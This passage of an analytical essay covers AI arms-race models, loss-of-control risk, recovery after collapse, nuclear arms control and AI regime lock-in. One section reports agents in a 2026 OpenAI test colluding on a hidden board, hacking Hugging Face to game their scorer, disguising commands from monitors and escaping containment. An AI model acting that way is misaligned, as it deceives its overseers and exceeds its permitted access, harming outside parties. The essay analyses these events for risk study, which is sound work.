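A race makes such methods harder to develop. Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to take people and computing power away from safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to point out mistakes. The outcome may also depend on whoever is least cautious. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about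 40%.

Armed forces could also give up control gradually as they hand over decisions to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that earlier military tools changed only what people could do in war, while AI also affects what they decide to do. It warns that armies may hand over these decisions because of threats that AI suppliers have exaggerated. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a hypothetical example in which military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and might accept that risk to avoid defeat.

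### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could push careful developers into taking risks. The journal *AI & Society* published their model in 2016. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

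*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

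Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has a capability of 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.5. Letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B, so B cuts its precautions and overtakes A.

A can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.6, for a score of 0.3. To win, B would then have to cut its own safety below 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B does better by not overtaking. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, if the leader is ahead by *Δ*, its safety level is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, A's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%, even though neither team had become less competent.

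The teams behave differently if they know nobody's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

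*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

When teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Less capable teams therefore take bigger risks. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *µ* = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

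| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity or increasing *µ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

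Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take chances, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that states would be safer if they could follow each other's progress towards AGI. But the model varies only what teams know about capabilities, not whether they can check each other's precautions. Such checks could help them agree to take more care than they would alone, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of these agreements.

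The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the real competition. The model assumes that nobody can pause and resume, and that safety work always slows a team down, though some of it makes products more useful. Each team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, whereas real teams might underestimate the danger and so take even fewer precautions.

### Is racing self-defeating?

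People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. They conclude that such governments should not want to race.

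An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's existence. If AI can give one country such a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. The advantage would probably require a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, or see the danger coming and interfere. A rapid leap leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and competition diverts resources from that work. Katzke and Futerman add that the race might provoke a preventive attack, and that even a fully controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens.

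If racing is this dangerous, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a table of payoffs. On the reading that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

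If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so an agreement could work even if inspections were quite imperfect.

The result depends on how much a lone winner would gain. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would have to be more than 50% confident that the other would cooperate. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who trusted their engineers to control a superintelligence might well value winning alone that highly, and Katzke and Futerman have no estimate that would prove them wrong, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Yet they later conclude that the racers' assumption implies a high probability of it, when their argument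 shows only that the assumption raises the probability.

The argument that racing is self-defeating works best against people who call superintelligence all-powerful when they argue for racing but treat it as an ordinary weapon when they discuss safety. A government that expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage could still want to race, because it has not accepted the argument's premise that superintelligence would be all-powerful.

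### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had intended to keep them isolated from one another. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

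Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents soon discovered how to work out the string without exploiting the flaw. They expected an automated scorer to check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

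OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will not swarm and escape their testing environments, and that researchers do not think better security alone will solve the problem.

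The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can break rules together, on a large scale and without their developer noticing. It is much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to do well on a test. They depended on OpenAI's computers, controlled no weapons or power stations, and killed nobody. For a similar incident to lead to a terminal outcome, agents would have to stay hidden for much longer, defeat monitoring, and influence the training of later models. They would then need enough control over physical systems or people to survive an attempt to shut them down. The July agents made some progress on hiding what they did but were far from doing the rest.

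Later tests suggest that monitoring was also imperfect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. When OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, the agents reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. However, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

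These were commercial systems, and the incident does not show that competition with China or with other companies caused the failure. But armed forces and intelligence services buy the same kind of technology. A military project would probably be more secret, so its leaders might not invite outside investigators after an accident.

### Companies that slowed down

The incidents also led developers to slow down, which the simplest account of a race would not predict. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It announced the second pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected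 to have to pause again as AI developed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, even if it meant somewhat less growth.

In November, Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns, though CEO Dario Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

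These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes caution impossible. Companies lost time while rivals were developing similar products, and they moved engineers into safety work, which a race should discourage. However, the delays were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's was due to last about six weeks while smaller research projects continued. A company that paused for six weeks would lose its lead only if its closest rival were less than six weeks behind. Nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for a year while a competitor caught up.

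The companies had shown that they could slow down a little without a law, but Amodei said that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could ensure everyone complied. In September, Donald Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" because, he said, the United States was leading China by a lot and intended to keep its lead.

### If AI cannot improve itself quickly

Much of the fear of losing control rests on the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that progress can stall on whichever step is slowest, and that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, list his paper as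 perhaps one of the strongest arguments against it.

The dispute depends on how much capability each round of self-improvement adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round adds one unit and each later round adds *r* times as much as the previous one. If *r* is 0.7, the rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 units, and progress from self-improvement fades away. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs out, such as electricity or chips. AI programs that write much of the code for new AI may be an early sign of such a feedback loop, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, but their existence is not enough to determine *r*.

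If Thorstad is right, the risk is lower but does not disappear. Slow progress would give people more chances to notice a dangerous system and correct it. It would also weaken the main reason to race, because a country whose AI improved gradually probably could not get far ahead of all its rivals. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent. A society that came to depend on systems it could not correct might lose control gradually, over several decades, without any sudden leap in AI capabilities. Governments could also keep racing because they believed in rapid self-improvement, even if they were wrong.

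### Reasoning about something nobody can picture

James Fearon doubts that anyone can say much about superintelligence. He asks how people can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, they cannot yet conceive of. This is a fair challenge to detailed stories about what a superintelligence would do, because a writer can give it any power the story requires.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being unlikely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare later became a real danger. The example shows that people can be harmed by things they failed to imagine, but it does not make any particular danger probable, because many other things people failed to imagine never existed.

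The case for caution needs only the modest claim that a system might outperform the people and software responsible for controlling it, not an account of superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack made that claim easier to examine, because investigators could study real messages and commands. Fearon's doubt is still a strong objection to putting a precise probability on extinction by superintelligence.

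### Buying time with a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control over AI is a reason to race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, a country with no lead would have to keep going even if it saw that something was wrong.

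The race model partly supports him. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*Δ*/*e*), so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. This requires a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5, and a lead of 1 when enmity is 1. A policy of openly seeking dominance could therefore fail even if it lengthened the lead, because it might increase enmity by as much or more.

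Leads are also easy to lose. Spies can steal a finished model, saving a rival years of work. If the theft left the two sides level, *Δ* would fall to zero and so would the winner's precautions. Extreme secrecy might prevent theft, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it could deter talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few secure places would make the project easier to attack.

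The lead also has to belong to whoever decides whether to spend it on safety. If American companies were a year ahead of China but only weeks ahead of each other, none of them could spend a year on safety unless the others agreed to do the same or the government forced them to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would do so. They say that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intended. They also think Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and topple the Chinese government with bearable losses, and they doubt that either would be easy.

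Aschenbrenner is right that a developer under less pressure can take more care. But that is mainly a reason for a developer already in the lead to keep its lead and use it to work more carefully. It is a weaker reason to race for a bigger lead, because racing would bring dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knew how to control them.

### How severe, how widespread and how lasting

Loss of control over AI would not necessarily be terminal. In a mild case, people might lose control of a program for a few days and then shut it down. Agents that spread through the world's networks could do far more damage, but humanity could still survive and recover. A terminal outcome would require a system powerful enough to kill or permanently subjugate people, with aims that led it to do so. Nobody has built such a system, but there is no known reason why one could not exist.

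A severe loss of control would almost certainly be global. Software can cross borders in seconds, and an AI that needed land, energy or computers would have no reason to take them only from the countries that had raced. States that had stayed out of the race might be unable to defend themselves, because the strongest AI systems would be under someone else's control or no one's.

Loss of control is persistent partly by definition, since humans have lost control only if they can no longer correct the system. With a superintelligence, the loss could easily be permanent, because the system could use its advantage to prevent anyone from building a rival. A weaker system would have to keep defeating people who studied its mistakes, cut off its electricity and tried again, and a single failure might end its control.

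## Whether the damage or the competition could be reversed

Loss of control over AI is partly defined as lasting, but the other results of a military competition might not last. Survivors might rebuild after a war. Rival governments might stop competing, as the superpowers partly did after the 1980s. A state that won might later lose power. Achieving one of these would not bring about the others. A rebuilt civilisation could restart the race that ruined it, and a treaty that ended the race would not free anyone from a government that had already won.

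### Recovery after a collapse

Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who imagined the Doomsday Machine, also estimated how long the American economy would need to recover from nuclear wars of different sizes. His table in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) covers a country that then had about 180 million people:

| American deaths | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
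| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn (1959) argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* that an all-out war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still a limited one. The Hoover Institution quotes his remark that "disasters come in very different sizes". He was arguing against the common belief that any all-out war would end in mutual annihilation, which would make it pointless to compare one war with another.

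Economic recovery time in the table rises almost in a straight line, by roughly half a year for each additional million deaths. The table includes no death toll beyond which the economy fails to recover, even though nearly nine in ten Americans are dead in the last row. Kahn may have been right about the smaller wars and badly wrong about the larger ones, and the table doesn't show where his estimates would start to fail.

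Kahn supported this claim by dividing the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everything else. He thought the cities depended on the B country, which could survive without them and rebuild them in about ten years. He also pointed to the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth, and an area with 40% of its population and industry to German occupation, yet rebuilt in six years. This comparison appears in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of highlights from Kahn's books.

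The Soviet case is good evidence that an industrial society can survive enormous material losses. But the Soviet state never stopped functioning, its eastern factories kept running, its allies sent food and trucks, and it took machinery from Germany afterwards. After a large nuclear war, a country might have no government to organise rebuilding and no ally in better condition.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, was less sure than Kahn. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), it judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But the survivors would come disproportionately from the countryside, lack some key industrial and technical skills, and have to organise themselves. The report said that the speed of economic recovery, and even the possibility of genuine recovery, "seem to be beyond calculation".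 An appendix added that analysts had not yet properly formulated the problem of national recovery, let alone solved it.

Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. His reading of history is fair, but the record contains no industrial society that collapsed together with all its trading partners. A severe nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic could cause such a collapse, and survivors would have no outside help.

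Survivors would probably still have most of the world's written knowledge, because libraries exist in nearly every inhabited region and books do not need electricity. Books are a poor substitute for experience, though. A competent mechanic could learn to build a simple generator from a manual, but making advanced chips takes specialists, suppliers in many countries and machines that only a few companies can build. Survivors might keep bicycles, radio and basic medicine while losing modern computing for generations.

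Metal would be easy to find, because ruined cities are full of it. Energy would be harder, because the first industrial societies burned coal from near the surface, and much of that is now gone. In a 2015 essay, the science writer Lewis Dartnell thought it would be difficult but possible for a society to industrialise again without fossil fuels, using charcoal, wind and water power. He noted that Brazil already makes iron with charcoal. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill judged that enough accessible coal probably remains for one recovery, which he saw as a reason to leave it in the ground.

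How fast the surviving population grows may matter more than its size. If 99% of humanity died, the remaining 82 million people would need about 460 years to return to today's 8.2 billion at a growth rate of 1% a year. If only 90% died but the survivors grew by 0.05% a year, closer to the rate before industrialisation, they would need about 4,600 years. Recovery from the smaller catastrophe would take ten times as long because the survivors could not restore the farming and medicine that allow rapid growth.

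AI could help or hinder a recovery. A small model on a surviving laptop could explain how to purify water or treat an infection. But a society that had left skilled work to AI for a generation would lose those skills when it lost its data centres. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a computer virus that spreads through the AI systems behind banking, health care and defence, with a slow recovery because experts have to rebuild or replace the damaged systems. His first intuition, as he describes it, is that this general kind of decay is highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, since he sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe.

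A society with tens of millions of survivors, usable land and most of its books would more likely than not recover, but this judgement is based on partial examples, and recovery could take many centuries. A society that recovered would also regain the ability to build the weapons that caused the collapse.

### How far the nuclear arms race went into reverse

States can give up most of their stock of a weapon they once raced to build. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,187.

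Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how both superpowers made their competition less stable, and more dangerous for themselves, by building larger weapons, missiles with several warheads and better defences. They responded with treaties that restricted the most destabilising systems. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range forces.

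Inspectors could check compliance by measuring physical objects. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The method worked without much disruption to the missile bases.

The inspections also needed leaders who would accept them. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and allowed foreign inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. In 1991 he and George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel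 for power stations.

The deepest cuts therefore came as the political conflict was ending. This suggests that a treaty may struggle to restrain an AI race between governments that still expect to fight each other. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, because the two sides signed it in 1987, while they were still rivals.

Much of the nuclear competition was never reversed. Governments still know how to make the bombs. India, Pakistan and North Korea have built arsenals since the peak, and South Africa is the only state to have dismantled an arsenal it built itself. Several arms control agreements have also ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, which replaced the original START, expired in February 2026.

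Kahn foresaw one obstacle to eliminating all nuclear weapons. In passages that Wohlstetter reproduces, he wrote that a nuclear power could easily hide hundreds of bombs and would have an incredible advantage if a disarmament agreement broke down. A hidden stock of 100 bombs adds less than 1% to a world arsenal of 12,187, but it would be a monopoly if all other bombs had been dismantled. Each round of cuts therefore makes cheating more rewarding and requires better inspections.

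### Why states kept the bomb

Matthew Rendall studied this failure in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He describes nuclear weapons as locked in, meaning that societies have arranged themselves around the technology in ways that make it very hard to remove. Walker (2020) calls a similar condition "embeddedness" and considers how states might undo it.

Rendall's summary of his article gives two causes. One is that people disagreed about the danger when it would have been easiest to act. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy after 1945, and some even wanted a world government. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology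 is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

The other cause is that many people believe nuclear weapons prevent major wars. In exchange for fewer wars, states accept a small yearly chance of a much worse one. Rendall borrows the name "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of rare but terrible dangers. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later generations and other countries. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, for illustration, each 30-year generation could find its own 14% chance of war tolerable, even though the chance over ten generations would be 78%.

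Rendall does not think most people reason this selfishly. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians believe nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as distant and feel they can do nothing about it. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) compares nuclear war with asteroids and hundred-year floods, which successive governments also fail to address.

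His account explains why nuclear weapons still exist better than it explains how many there are. It would seem equally well supported if the same incentives had kept the arsenals at 70,000 warheads. Lock-in evidently did not prevent very large cuts, which matter a great deal if fewer warheads mean less soot.

Rendall thinks the same logic may apply to AI. He doubts the common view that the worst is over once developers align the first superintelligence with human intentions, because alignment could be a long and messy process, and a solution that works for one system might not last. The total risk could then be high even if the risk in each period looked small. He quotes an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that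 is.

AI fits the first half of Rendall's account closely, since experts now disagree about whether it threatens humanity at all. It may be harder to give up than nuclear weapons in one respect, because it brings its users money and convenience every day, whereas the benefit of deterrence is the absence of a war. Companies, hospitals and armies that reorganise around AI will have practical reasons to resist any limit on it, whatever they think of the danger.

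### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching a crew cut it into pieces, but when a company deletes an AI model, they cannot know whether anyone kept a copy. Ideas are even harder to withdraw, because researchers remember them and take them to new jobs. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the atomic bomb, and that AI can change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

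Monitoring the hardware is more promising. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town. The buildings and their cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Only a few companies can make the chips, so governments could record where the chips go. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start with computing power.

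Yonadav Shavit proposed one such scheme in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that a developer could not easily move forbidden work to undeclared machines. Shavit designed the scheme so that developers would not have to reveal their models or data to a rival.

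Even if the scheme worked, better algorithms would steadily weaken it. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained with about 550 in five years' time. That many chips would be much harder for inspectors to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

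Kahn pointed out in 1960 that people who draft an agreement have to anticipate years of human ingenuity, while a cheat knows everything they knew and has the whole life of the agreement to find a way round it. AI makes this problem worse because it can help with the search. A limit on hardware is therefore more likely to delay the competition than to end it. The delay could still be valuable if states used it to learn how to control advanced systems. Inspections would only have to catch a violation before it gave the cheat a decisive lead.

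Counting chips also cannot show what a model will do. Fujimoto and Benz see no AI equivalent of the neutron detector, meaning an instrument that experts on both sides would trust to reveal a harmful system in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence. Promises about battlefield systems are also hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire and one that fires without it can be the same machine with different software, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

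### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI it builds. Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

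These are confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz think they may suit the present better than formal arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. There is some encouragement in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972. A similar delay would be much more dangerous with AI if its capabilities keep growing at close to their recent pace.

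The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are older and narrower. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their latest task was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so one state can block a result. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote did not bind the states that are building the weapons.

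Even a strong treaty from these talks would not restrict most of the AI competition, because it would cover only weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. A government could obey it and still race to build superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues review much more ambitious plans for a worldwide moratorium, an international agency, and an international monopoly on advanced AI research. The monopoly would resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and the newer ones face some of the same obstacles. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research has a better chance, because it could succeed even if the other initiatives failed. It would make it more likely that whoever first built a superintelligence knew how to align it, but it would not stop the race.

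### Whether a winner could get far enough ahead

If nobody stops the race, one state might win it. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other country.

They question whether the leading country would be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Suppose AI capabilities rise through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. The leader would also have to turn better software into military power, which takes large numbers of weapons and factories to build them. Slow progress in robotics could delay this for years.

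Rivals would meanwhile try to catch up. Copying an advance is often easier than making it, and a rival can use a leading model's answers to train its own model, or steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop the best-funded operations by foreign states. They put AI companies at level two or three. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to use the model. Rivals that could not steal the model might sabotage it instead.

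These are good reasons to expect small leads in normal conditions. They are weaker if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, because a lead of a few months could then amount to a large difference in capability. A stolen copy would also become outdated much sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether anyone could gain a large enough lead.

Espionage against the leading country's AI models protects other countries only while they have independent governments and their own computers. Once a winner had disarmed every rival, no foreign state would be left to steal its models. Espionage therefore makes domination less likely to begin, but gives little reason to expect it to end.

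### How AGI could preserve a regime

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of aims almost perfectly and to run institutions that pursued them for millions, or even trillions, of years. If they are right, it isn't safe to assume that a future empire would end just because every past one has.

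Their argument starts with the storage of information. Successors forget or reinterpret a human ruler's wishes, but a computer can store a detailed description of those wishes and repair any damage to it. Suppose a regime keeps three copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check. If the computer restores the version that most copies share, the chance that errors spoil a majority is about 0.03%, or about 0.001% with five copies. The regime can make the risk as small as it likes by adding copies and checking them more often.

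The regime would then need officials to carry out its aims faithfully. AGI systems could do this work without aging or seeking power for themselves, if their developers had solved the alignment problem. When a new situation made the founders' instructions unclear, the systems could work out what the founders would have wanted. The regime could compare the systems with stored originals and replace any whose aims had drifted. If it also controlled all military power, it would have no human army that might rebel and no foreign enemy that might invade.

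Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such a regime is possible, not that anyone will build one. Their argument also depends heavily on alignment. A winner that could not control its AI would be in the same danger from it as everyone else. Keeping many copies protects against independent errors, but not against a mistake in the original instructions. A trick that deceived one AI guard might also deceive every other guard with the same design.

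The usual reply is that regimes decay from within. Rulers die and their heirs quarrel, officials hide bad news, economies stagnate, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. AI could weaken each of these causes, but only gradually. In its early years, a regime would still need human engineers and officers, and its founders might fall out before they agreed on which aims to make permanent. History is a good guide to that period, but a much poorer guide to a government that no longer needed people to work or fight for it.

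Martin rates the severity of stable global totalitarianism as moderate to high but its plausibility as low. He notes that totalitarian states are rare and thinks AI is more likely to lead to somewhat more authoritarian government. He makes an exception for powerful tools of persuasion, whose effects he finds hard to analyse. The rarity of past totalitarian states is weak evidence here too, because none of them had AI.

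### What a thousand years requires

A regime can last for a very long time without being indestructible. Applied to a regime's yearly chance of ending, the annual-hazard formula gives these chances of survival:

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

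If the regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years, as long as the Soviet Union existed, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, it would probably last a millennium and has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. People living under the regime could not easily tell which rate applied, because at either rate it would probably survive any given decade.

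Nobody knows which rate would apply, and averaging the two would be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the winner's regime has the 1% rate and a 10% chance that AI has lowered its rate to 0.01%. The chance that the regime lasts 1,000 years is then about 9%, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely case, in which AI has made it durable. The figure depends mainly on whether AI could make even a few regimes durable, so evidence that most regimes decay does little to lower it.

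The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant. A regime might become more secure as it perfected its surveillance, or weaker as it faced problems its founders had not foreseen. But the rate would have to stay low for the whole period. Even after nine centuries at a low rate, a regime that faced a rate of 1% a year for the next century would have only a 37% chance of surviving it.

### Domination without mass death

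The winner of a military AI race could take over the world without killing anyone. Its rivals might surrender once they saw resistance was hopeless, and its machines might then keep order without violence. Its rule would be global, since it would cover even countries that had never joined the race, and persistent if nobody could end it. Whether it would be terminal would depend on how the winner treated the people under it.

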